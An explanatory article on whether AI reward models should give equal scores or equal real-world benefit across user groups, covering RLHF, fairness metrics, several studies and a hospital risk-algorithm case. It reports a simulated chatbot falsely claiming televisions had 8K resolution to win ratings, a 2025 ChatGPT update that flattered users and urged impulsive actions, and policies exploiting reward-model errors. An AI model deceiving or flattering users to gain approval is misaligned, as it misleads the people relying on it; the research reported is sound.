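# Equal reward-model scores or equal real-world benefit across groups of users

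## How a reward model stands between users and the benefit they get

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number, called a score, to a response to a prompt. The companies behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use reward models in training. People or other AI systems judge which of two responses is better, and the reward model learns to predict those judgements. The assistant then learns to write responses that get high scores. The score stands in for human judgement because asking people at every step of training would be impractical.

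The same scores shape the assistant for everyone who uses it, but they may not serve everyone equally well. A developer who wants to correct this has to decide what should be equal. It could be a property of the reward model's scores, such as the average that each group of users receives, or the real-world benefit each group gets from the assistant, which the scores may overstate for one group and understate for another.

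### From comparisons to a score

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a strong model at this stage. Given a sentence to complete about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. A model with the full training answered in two sentences.

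The classic training method, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, has three stages. Staff first fine-tuned the language model on about 10,000 examples so that it learned to answer prompts. Next they collected comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on them. Finally, the assistant wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely.

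Reward models are trained on comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgements. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The second answer won. The training record contains only the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer.

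To turn such records into scores, most developers assume a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the judge preferred, $y_l$ the response the judge rejected, and $r(x,y)$ the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so equal scores give a probability of one half and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Only the difference between two scores matters, so scores have no fixed zero.

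Training looks for the $r$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does so by minimizing a loss:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the collection of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. If the reward model puts the Ramaphosa answer 2 points ahead, the loss on that comparison is 0.13. If it puts the Zuma answer 2 points ahead, the loss is 2.13. (In practice $r$ is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.)

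The last stage trains the assistant to raise the score, under a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The assistant, or "policy", is $\pi$, which gives a probability for each possible response to every prompt. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, and $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and is zero when they are the same. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. At $\beta = 0.1$, a change that raises the average score by 1 point improves the objective only if it adds less than 10 units of divergence. Developers include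 the penalty because the reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained only to raise the score can end up exploiting them.

Both formulas are averages, and neither has a term for who the user is. A group that supplies 2% of the comparisons gets 2% of the weight in the loss. Similarly, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, expect reward models to be unfair because neither the preference data nor the Bradley-Terry model explicitly accounts for groups.

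The training process has grown since 2022. Lambert describes the recipe as one part of a longer process in which developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the comparisons directly. But human feedback still has a central place in this phase of training, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere.

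### One request, from question to outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated shops in which a chatbot could see a table of each product's features and the shopper could not. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution and asked which of three sets to buy. A chatbot that had learned from ratings evaluators gave at the end of the conversation said that two of the sets had 8K resolution, when neither did.

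A reward model takes the shopper's question $x$ and the response $y$ and gives a score $r(x,y)$, quite possibly a high one, because the response is clear, specific and welcome. The model gives this score before the shopper has believed the answer, paid for option A, taken it home and found out what it cannot do. Its only inputs are $x$ and $y$, so the score does not take these later events into account.

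Liang and colleagues call the conversation the interaction phase and what follows the acting phase, and they say the user's real gain comes in the acting phase. They score a shopper 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a set without the required feature. Any other shopper's score is the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have done scores 0.8. The shopper above scores −1. An honest reply that no set in the shop had 8K would have been less pleasant to read but would have left that shopper with 0.

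A user's benefit is how much better off they are than if they had not used the assistant, so calculating it takes one more subtraction. A shopper who would have found the same $1,000 set by reading the labels scored 0.8 on the measure but got no benefit from the chatbot.

Users benefit from a response only after it has been scored, so a reward model can track that benefit only as well as the judges foresaw it. A judge who marks one piece of advice as more helpful is predicting what will happen to someone who takes it. Liang and colleagues point out that the advice itself can skew this prediction, because an over-optimistic answer makes the outcome look better. Sharma and colleagues add that most preference datasets record short-term preferences.

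Collecting ratings from real users instead of paid judges still does not measure benefit directly, because users can rate an answer as soon as it appears, before anything has come of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update of 25 April 2025 that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. The model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the problem cannot be attributed to the ratings alone.

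A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write $Y^*$ for what decision-makers care about but cannot observe, and $Y$ for the recorded outcome that a model predicts instead. For example, re-arrest is used in place of reoffending, a supervisor's review in place of job performance, and the cost of care in place of medical need. The last of these was used in a health-risk score that became the best-known case of the problem. The paper's framework covers predictive models, not text generators, but the structure carries over easily enough, with the judge's preference as $Y$ and benefit as $Y^*$.

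### What could be equal across groups

A group is a set of users who share a trait, such as age, language, religion or skill. Song and colleagues allow the trait to be fixed, contextual or socially constructed, and in their experiment they group people by academic field. They also note that users seldom mention the trait in a prompt, and that different groups ask different questions. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sensitive traits, which should make no difference, from unrestricted traits, which may. For example, a tutoring chatbot can reasonably adapt its explanation to a pupil's age, but not to their gender.

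Three quantities are candidates for parity, the requirement that something be equal, or nearly equal, across groups.

A group's *mean score* is the average score of the responses to its prompts. Song and colleagues count a reward model as fair when the mean scores of any two groups differ by no more than a small margin. Their definition assumes that the prompts and responses from each group are equally good. If they aren't, a gap in scores might only reflect a gap in quality.

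*Agreement rate* is how often the reward model ranks two responses as the members of a group do. Choi and colleagues use a smoother version. For each group, they average the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred, and they limit the largest gap between groups. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found roughly this sort of gap when it compared reward models on texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. Every model was less accurate on the African American Language texts, by 0.04 on average. The test varied the dialect of the texts, which is close to, but not the same as, measuring agreement with the people who speak it.

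The remaining candidate is *benefit*, and measuring it requires information that no reward model contains. A hypothetical case shows how benefit can differ from the other two. A city offers a $300 heating grant, and 100 people from each of two groups ask an assistant how to claim it. Only the members of group A have dealt with official forms before. Everyone gets the same sound answer.

| | Group A | Group B |
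|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Agreement rate | 75% | 75% |
| Would have claimed without the assistant | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Claimed after using the assistant | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Mean benefit per user | $120 | $30 |

An auditor who saw only the top two rows would report no disparity, but the bottom row shows that group A gained four times as much. We could just as easily invent a table with unequal scores and equal benefit, so we need evidence to know which pattern is common in real life.

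The debate over reward models takes its terms from research on fair prediction that predates chatbots. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines *demographic parity* as a requirement that decisions be independent of group, so a lender who uses a score to decide on loans must approve the same share of each group. The paper proposes *equalized odds*, which requires that independence only among people with the same true outcome. Those who would repay get loans at the same rate in every group, and so do those who would default. *Calibration* requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group. In an example from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), black and white defendants with a risk score of 7 reoffend at comparable rates.

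Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score cannot be calibrated within each group and also give equal average scores across groups to people with the same true outcome, unless prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. Anyone trying to make a score fair therefore has to choose which definition of fairness to use.

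Some fairness terms have also changed meaning slightly in work on reward models. Song and colleagues use "demographic parity" to mean equal mean scores across groups, while Choi and colleagues use it to mean equality in a form of agreement. Equalized odds has changed too. Hardt and colleagues compare people with the same true outcome, such as repaying a loan, whereas Choi and colleagues compare cases in which the reward model ranked the pair correctly, and cases in which it did not. A reward model can pass either of Choi and colleagues' tests without anyone recording what happened to any user.

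### Three positions

One position is that the reward model itself should be fair, meaning that its scores, or its agreement with people's preferences, should be equal across groups. Another is that benefit should be equal across groups, even if that requires unequal scores. A third is that developers should increase the benefit users get without requiring it to be equal.

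## The case for making the reward model itself fair

A developer can use the same reward model to score responses during reinforcement learning, filter training data, and pick the best of several finished responses, a method called best-of-n. If the reward model scores responses less accurately for some groups of users than for others, everything built with it may have the same problem. Advocates of a fair reward model want to fix this once, in the reward model itself, rather than separately in every product.

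*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias that grew in this way. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as female or male, or as black or white, for tasks in which the difference should not matter. They first fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 prompts that never mentioned a person, so that it would start with little demographic bias. Then they trained it against a public reward model for 1,000 steps. Its responses got higher scores, but they also differed more between the two versions of a prompt. The reward model was part of the cause, because it tended to give the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

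Collecting more balanced judgements may not remove this kind of bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared ten leading reward models and found consistent differences in values between those built on Meta's Llama language models and those built on Google's Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models from each family and controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data. A developer may therefore have to correct the reward model as well as the data.

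Reward models are also convenient to audit. An auditor needs only prompts, responses and scores, and can finish before anyone outside the company uses the assistant. Elle (2025) points out in *Reward Model Perspectives* that assistants often refuse to answer questions about their opinions or change their answers when the format of the question changes, whereas a reward model scores any answer. Measuring benefit would be much harder, because it would require releasing the assistant, following its users for weeks or months, recording private facts about their lives and estimating how they would have fared without it.

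Making the reward model fair can also be defended on principle. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) argues that training is fair only if it preserves the distinct preferences of different groups. On this view, a minority whose judgements are lost in a reward model's average is treated unfairly even if the assistant serves it well. Correcting this need not hurt the majority. In the paper's controlled test, learning each pattern of preferences separately raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

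### Equal mean scores

Song and colleagues, who compare average scores, set this condition for every pair of groups $G$ and $G'$:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X_G}[M(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X_{G'}}[M(x)]\,\Big|\le\epsilon$$

$M(x)$ is the score for a prompt and its response, $X_G$ is the distribution of prompts from group $G$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap allowed. To apply this criterion, Song and colleagues needed texts they could assume were equal in quality. They knew of no public collection of prompts that recorded users' traits, and responses from a language model might have introduced their own bias. They therefore used research papers and treated eight academic fields, from physics to quantitative finance, as the groups.

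Researchers took 2,000 papers from each of eight fields. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the paper's actual abstract. Eight reward models scored these responses. For every model, average scores differed significantly across fields, including between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields.

With 16,000 texts, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more than its significance. Song and colleagues report F-statistics, which compare the variation in scores between fields with the variation within them. Based on these, a paper's field accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores from ArmoRM, the model with the smallest F-statistic, and about 18% for the model with the largest.

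Some of the gaps could reflect real differences in quality. Experts wrote all the abstracts, but a title may reveal more about the abstract in some fields than in others, which would make some responses fit their prompts better. Six of the eight models gave high and low averages to much the same fields. That could be because the differences are real or because the models share a flaw, and three of the six came from overlapping teams. The averages from the other two, ArmoRM and Eurus, correlated negatively with those from Nemotron, the largest model tested (−0.26 and −0.74). Because these patterns conflict, at least some of the models must make errors that vary by field. It is less clear whether such errors affect training, since scores have no fixed zero and adding 2 points to every response to a physics prompt might leave the assistant unchanged.

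Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest. They divided each model's largest gap by its mean score. The two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, had the smallest percentages, with 12% for Nemotron and 10% for ArmoRM. The other six ranged from 40% to 263%. But these percentages depend on where the zero point of each model's scoring scale lies. By the F-statistic, which doesn't depend on the zero point, Nemotron was the second-least fair of the eight models, with field accounting for about 16% of the variation in its scores.

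In a larger comparison, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models gave higher scores to stereotypes or to sentences that contradicted them. Models with better RewardBench results tended to favour stereotypes about race and religion less often (correlations of 0.56 and 0.52 with avoiding stereotypes). For gender the correlation was −0.37, which was not statistically significant. One leading model was almost neutral on average because it favoured stereotypes about gender and occupation and disfavoured those about race and religion, so an overall bias score can hide opposite errors. Developers therefore can't assume that a more accurate reward model will also be fairer, and have to check each trait separately.

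Some researchers build equal scores into training. *APPA* (2026) gives more weight to groups with low rewards until a fairness index reaches 0.99, then returns to a plain average. The index is 1 when every group has identical rewards, even if all of them are low. In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) even out the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses across different kinds of data, such as examples about helpfulness and about avoiding harm. They note that this differs from the usual concern with social bias, although the same method could treat genders as the categories.

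### Equal agreement with people's preferences

Unlike mean scores, agreement rates don't depend on the reward model's zero point, because they use only how the model orders responses to the same prompt. They can also be compared across groups whose prompts and responses differ in quality.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, audited nine reward models using PRISM, in which more than 1,500 people from around the world talked to language models and rated the responses. If $\alpha(s)$ is the agreement rate for group $s$, the disparity for a trait is the largest difference between any two groups:

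$$\Delta=\max_{s,t}\,|\alpha(s)-\alpha(t)|$$

If a reward model agrees with members of one religion on 70% of pairs and with members of another on 60%, and every other religion falls in between, the disparity is 10 percentage points. Li and colleagues calculated this disparity for nine traits. The table gives its range across the nine models for six of those traits.

| Trait | Smallest disparity | Largest disparity |
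|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 points | 16.1 points |
| English proficiency | 4.2 points | 11.1 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Location | 2.7 points | 8.1 points |
| Gender | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Age | 1.0 points | 5.4 points |

The contrast between religion and gender is probably smaller than it looks. The measure compares the best- and worst-served groups, and the gap between them tends to grow when there are more groups or when some are small. Elsewhere in the study, Li and colleagues list ten religious groups, including Sikhs and followers of folk religions, but only three genders. One reward model's religious disparity of 10.1 points was not statistically significant. But most of the religious disparities were significant, as were all but one of those for location, so chance doesn't explain the whole pattern.

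A reward model can also have a low agreement rate with a group because the group's members disagree with one another about similar responses, and no single set of scores can match all of them. A fairer test would compare each group's agreement rate with the highest rate any reward model could reach for that group.

Li and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models. They had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and they compared the scores of the answers. Answers in the voice of a non-religious person averaged −6.33, against −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. Their method, Fair Reward Modeling or FaRM, takes pairs of answers with large gaps and trains the reward model to score them alike. It minimizes

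$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a^1)-r_\theta(x,a^2))^2\big]+\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta^{(0)}\rVert^2$$

Here $a^1$ and $a^2$ are answers to the same question $x$ in the voices of two groups, $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters, and $\theta^{(0)}$ is their values before the repair. The left-hand term penalizes unequal scores, the right-hand term penalizes changes to the model, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The model stays as it was at $\lambda=1$, while at $\lambda=0$ a model that gives every answer the same score is a perfect solution, though useless for training.

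For a reward model built on Llama, FaRM reduced the average disparity across the nine traits from 0.055 to 0.031, or from 5.5 to 3.1 points. Its accuracy fell:

| Test of the Llama reward model | Before FaRM | After FaRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Harder chat | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 94.5 | 86.1 |

Li and colleagues call this a slight compromise, but the error rate on the chat test more than doubled, from 8.4% to 18.2%. Losing accuracy can make a reward model look fairer, because one that ranked responses at random would agree with every group about half the time. This doesn't seem to fully explain the result, since Li and colleagues say that agreement rose for groups the model had served badly. But agreement fell slightly for some groups it had served well, which raises the worry about levelling down, or reaching equality partly by making some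 people worse off.

FaRM also assumes that the paired answers deserve equal scores. The loss doesn't account for whether one answer is more accurate or better argued than the other. And when a language model imitates a Buddhist, the result may be a caricature that actual Buddhists would also score lower.

Elle compared seven reward models with opinion surveys of Americans. The study had each model score the possible answers to 493 survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how close these came to the real answers of 60 groups. Some models were closer to every group than others were, but the order of the groups, from closest to furthest, tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order was most consistent for income groups (0.91) and hardly consistent for citizenship (0.05). The models came closest to people from the American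 South with less formal education. Telling a reward model which group to represent made little difference.

The conversion to percentages may explain part of this consistency. A reward model whose scores lie close together will produce nearly even percentages, which will best match groups whose members are evenly divided, whatever their opinions. The study is therefore weaker evidence about whose opinions reward models favor than about whether they fit some groups better than others.

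### Fairness as a constraint on training

FaRM repairs a finished reward model. Choi and colleagues instead train the reward model under limits on unfairness from the start, a method they call FARO. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the response people actually preferred, $S$ a sensitive trait such as gender, and $U$ an unrestricted trait such as age. Choi and colleagues offer three constraints, each of which limits the gap between groups in a different average of $p$:

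| Constraint | Average that must be nearly equal for every group $i$ |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\mathbb{E}[p\mid S=i]$ |
| Equalized odds | $\mathbb{E}[p\mid S=i,\,Y=y]$, for $y=1$ and $y=0$ |
| Counterfactual fairness | $\mathbb{E}[p\mid S=i,\,U=k]$, for every value $k$ |

$Y$ is 1 when the reward model ranks the pair as people did and 0 otherwise. The name of the last constraint is a little misleading, because counterfactual fairness usually concerns what would happen if the same person belonged to another group. This version compares different people who share an unrestricted trait, such as women and men of the same age.

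To enforce a constraint, Choi and colleagues add it to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; L_{\text{NLL}}(\phi)+\lambda^{\top}C(\phi)$$

$L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters, $C$ lists how far the model exceeds each limit, and $\lambda$ contains a penalty for each limit. Training alternates between adjusting $\phi$ to lower the total under the current penalties and updating the penalties themselves. A penalty rises if the model still exceeds that limit and falls if the model is below it. To save computation, the method compares each group with a single reference group, so nine groups need 8 comparisons instead of 36.

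Choi and colleagues guarantee that the finished model exceeds the limits by no more than a small slack, $\varepsilon_T$, plus a statistical error that depends on the size of the smallest group. If that group has 100 comparisons instead of 10,000, the error is ten times larger, so the guarantee is weakest for the people whom the data already represent worst. The proof also averages the parameters from successive rounds of training and assumes convexity, a mathematical property that makes this averaging safe but that neural networks generally lack. The guarantee is therefore a reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't prove that a given reward model is fair.

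For the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotyping. In one BBQ item, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. Unless the text gives more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. On ambiguous items like this, the bias score for the language model Gemma fell from 14.7 to 6.8 under demographic parity, while accuracy barely changed, from 63.9% to 63.2%. Bias also fell in two other language models, from 11.9 to 9.0 and from 11.4 to 8.0, under the most effective constraint for each. Equalized odds helped least in all three models.

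These results are encouraging, and the loss of accuracy is far smaller than with FaRM. However, the comparison is with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without constraints, so some of the improvement may have come from training on PRISM rather than from the constraints.

### From a fair reward model to a fair assistant

Users deal with the assistant and never see the reward model, so this position needs fairness to carry over from one to the other. Choi and colleagues present a theorem to this effect. They compare two assistants that start from the same policy and train with the same penalty $\beta$. One uses the FARO reward model and the other uses a plain reward model from the same data:

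$$\Delta(\pi^{\text{fair}})\le\Delta(\pi^{\text{plain}})+\varepsilon_T$$

$\Delta(\pi)$ is the largest difference between groups in how likely the assistant is to behave in some specified way. The theorem bounds this difference only relative to the plain assistant. If the plain assistant gives a good response to 90% of one group's prompts and 60% of another's, the theorem would allow the fair one to have the same 30-point gap. The theorem also covers only what the assistant writes, so it doesn't limit differences in how much users benefit.

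The proof begins with the known solution to the training problem, in which the trained policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training does shift more probability towards a response when it leads another response to the same prompt by more points. But the proof's conclusion that a reward model with smaller gaps between groups must produce a policy with smaller gaps doesn't follow, because the trained policy also depends on the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which may already treat the groups differently.

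Suppose every prompt has one better and one worse response, and people in both groups always prefer the better one. The starting policy gives the better response to 80% of group A's prompts and 50% of group B's. With $\beta=1$, if the reward model scores the better response $d$ points higher, the odds of that response are multiplied by $e^d$.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response before training | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
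| **Fair reward model:** lead of the better response | 1 | 1 | none |
| Better response after training | 91.6% | 73.1% | 18.5 points |
| **Unfair reward model:** lead of the better response | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Better response after training | 86.8% | 87.0% | 0.2 points |

The fair reward model satisfies demographic parity exactly, since it gives the better response a probability of 73% in both groups. The unfair one gives it 62% in group A and 87% in group B. Yet the unfair one produces the more equal assistant, because it favors the better response more strongly in group B, which started behind. If both groups had started at 50%, the fair reward model would have produced equal results. The theorem concerns reward models trained on the same data, and these two are invented, so the example does not disprove it. But the proof relies on the faulty step and offers no other support for the theorem.

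Choi and colleagues also bound how much training can widen a gap already present in the starting policy. The bound is $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved. Once $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ reaches 0.5, the bound is 1, or 100 percentage points, and no longer rules anything out.

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether fairness carries over from a reward model to an assistant. The BBQ test doesn't settle this, because the reward model chose the answers and no assistant learned from it. In another test, the FARO reward models picked the best of ten responses from a language model, and their choices were less toxic on average than unselected responses. This is evidence that fairness carries over in best-of-n selection, but the test didn't involve training a model.

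Demir and colleagues trained assistants with methods meant to reduce bias. One method pushes the mean scores for the two versions of each prompt closer together during reinforcement learning, which slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it. On a test of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, the final assistant treated demographic groups much less equally than the starting model had. Another method compares responses meant for the two groups under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "he" and "she". This method scored best when three language models judged the written answers for consistency, but its assistant still treated groups less evenly than the starting model had. The assistants kept most of the gain in helpfulness. So a developer can reduce the bias that a reward model adds, but equalizing the average score is a crude way to do it.

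Bias in reward-model scores can affect the pictures an image generator produces. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with images of people of different races and adjusted them to raise their scores from several reward models. The prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", did not mention race. With two of the reward models, an automatic classifier labelled the person White in more than 80% of the images that had originally shown a Black person. Only about 10% changed in this way when the researchers instead optimized a measure of fine visual detail that was not learned from data, so the optimization process alone can't explain the result. Optimizing for a third reward model raised the rate of sexually explicit images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

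### Whether these studies measured benefit

None of these studies measured what users gained. Song and colleagues scored paper abstracts, Elle used survey answers, and Abdel Magid and colleagues examined pictures. Demir and colleagues used benchmarks and language models as judges. PRISM comes closest, because its participants judged responses to their own prompts, but they did so during the conversation, before they could know whether the advice would help. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss later harms to users, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez say they did not test what happens when developers use the reward models in practice.

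Some versions of the position depend more than others on evidence about outcomes. If a reward model gives the same response a lower score because the prompt mentions a woman, and her gender is irrelevant to the task, the score is wrong and a developer can correct it without knowing anything about outcomes. Equal mean scores and equal agreement rates are harder to justify without such evidence. An advocate can defend equal agreement on principle, as a way of giving every group's judgements the same influence. But anyone who wants it because they expect it to make the assistant equally useful to each group needs evidence that higher agreement comes with greater benefit.

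## The case for judging by benefit: the lesson of the health-risk score

The argument for judging an assistant by benefit draws on a case from American hospitals. Software accurately predicted the quantity it was built to predict for two groups of patients, but still directed help away from the sicker group. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied this algorithm, which health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Companies usually keep such software secret, so outside researchers can seldom tell why it treats groups differently, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' medical records.

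### How the algorithm chose patients

Many health systems run care management programmes that give people with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with primary care doctors. The programmes are expensive, so health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most. Identifying those patients directly would mean estimating how each one would do with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they predict need, which is easier. By industry estimates, they use software to make this prediction for about 200 million people in the United States each year.

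The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including details such as age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to produce a risk score for the following year. It did not use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. Primary care doctors looked at background information on those above the 55th and considered whether to enrol them.

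The algorithm predicted the total cost of a patient's care. This was a reasonable choice because part of the programme's purpose was to save money, insurers already hold detailed records of costs, and sicker people generally cost more. It was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. To test whether patients with the same score were equally ill, they counted each patient's active chronic conditions. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.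 Based on earlier studies, the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same help. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They took a White patient above the threshold and a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

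### The audits it would have passed

Several common tests of fairness would have missed the problem. The table applies five tests to the hospital's data.

| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score if only the patient's race were different | none | none |
| Average score, as a percentile | 50 | 52 |
| Records above the threshold for automatic enrolment | about 2.8% | about 4.5% |
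| Actual cost at the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
| Chronic conditions at the enrolment threshold | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The result in the top row follows from leaving race out of the score's inputs. As Autor (2025) explains in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, patients with identical medical histories got identical scores whatever their race. An auditor who changed only the patient's race, as Demir and colleagues did with prompts, would have found no difference in scores.

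The percentages in the third row come from a rough calculation. About 3% of records were above the threshold, and Black patients accounted for 17.7% of those but only 11.9% of all records. An auditor who wanted equal selection rates would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, and equalising the rates would have taken places away from them.

The fourth row matters most here because it compares the algorithm's scores with the label it was trained to predict, which was cost. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, though not for health. Patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs whatever their race. Even in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

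The two measures gave different results because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Raw averages don't show the shortfall because Black patients were so much sicker that they cost more overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for white patients.

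Doctors' judgement did little to correct the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores, the figure would have been 26.9%.

### What happened when the label changed

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3%.

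| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3% by risk score. The illness model also found fewer of the most expensive patients, so a health system that cared only about total spending would have a reason to keep the old label. But these programmes mainly reduce avoidable costs, and the two models were almost equal at finding those. The top 3% of patients accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs under the total-cost model and 18.2% under the illness model.

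The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company kept its inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the new label included the quantity the researchers used to measure the bias.

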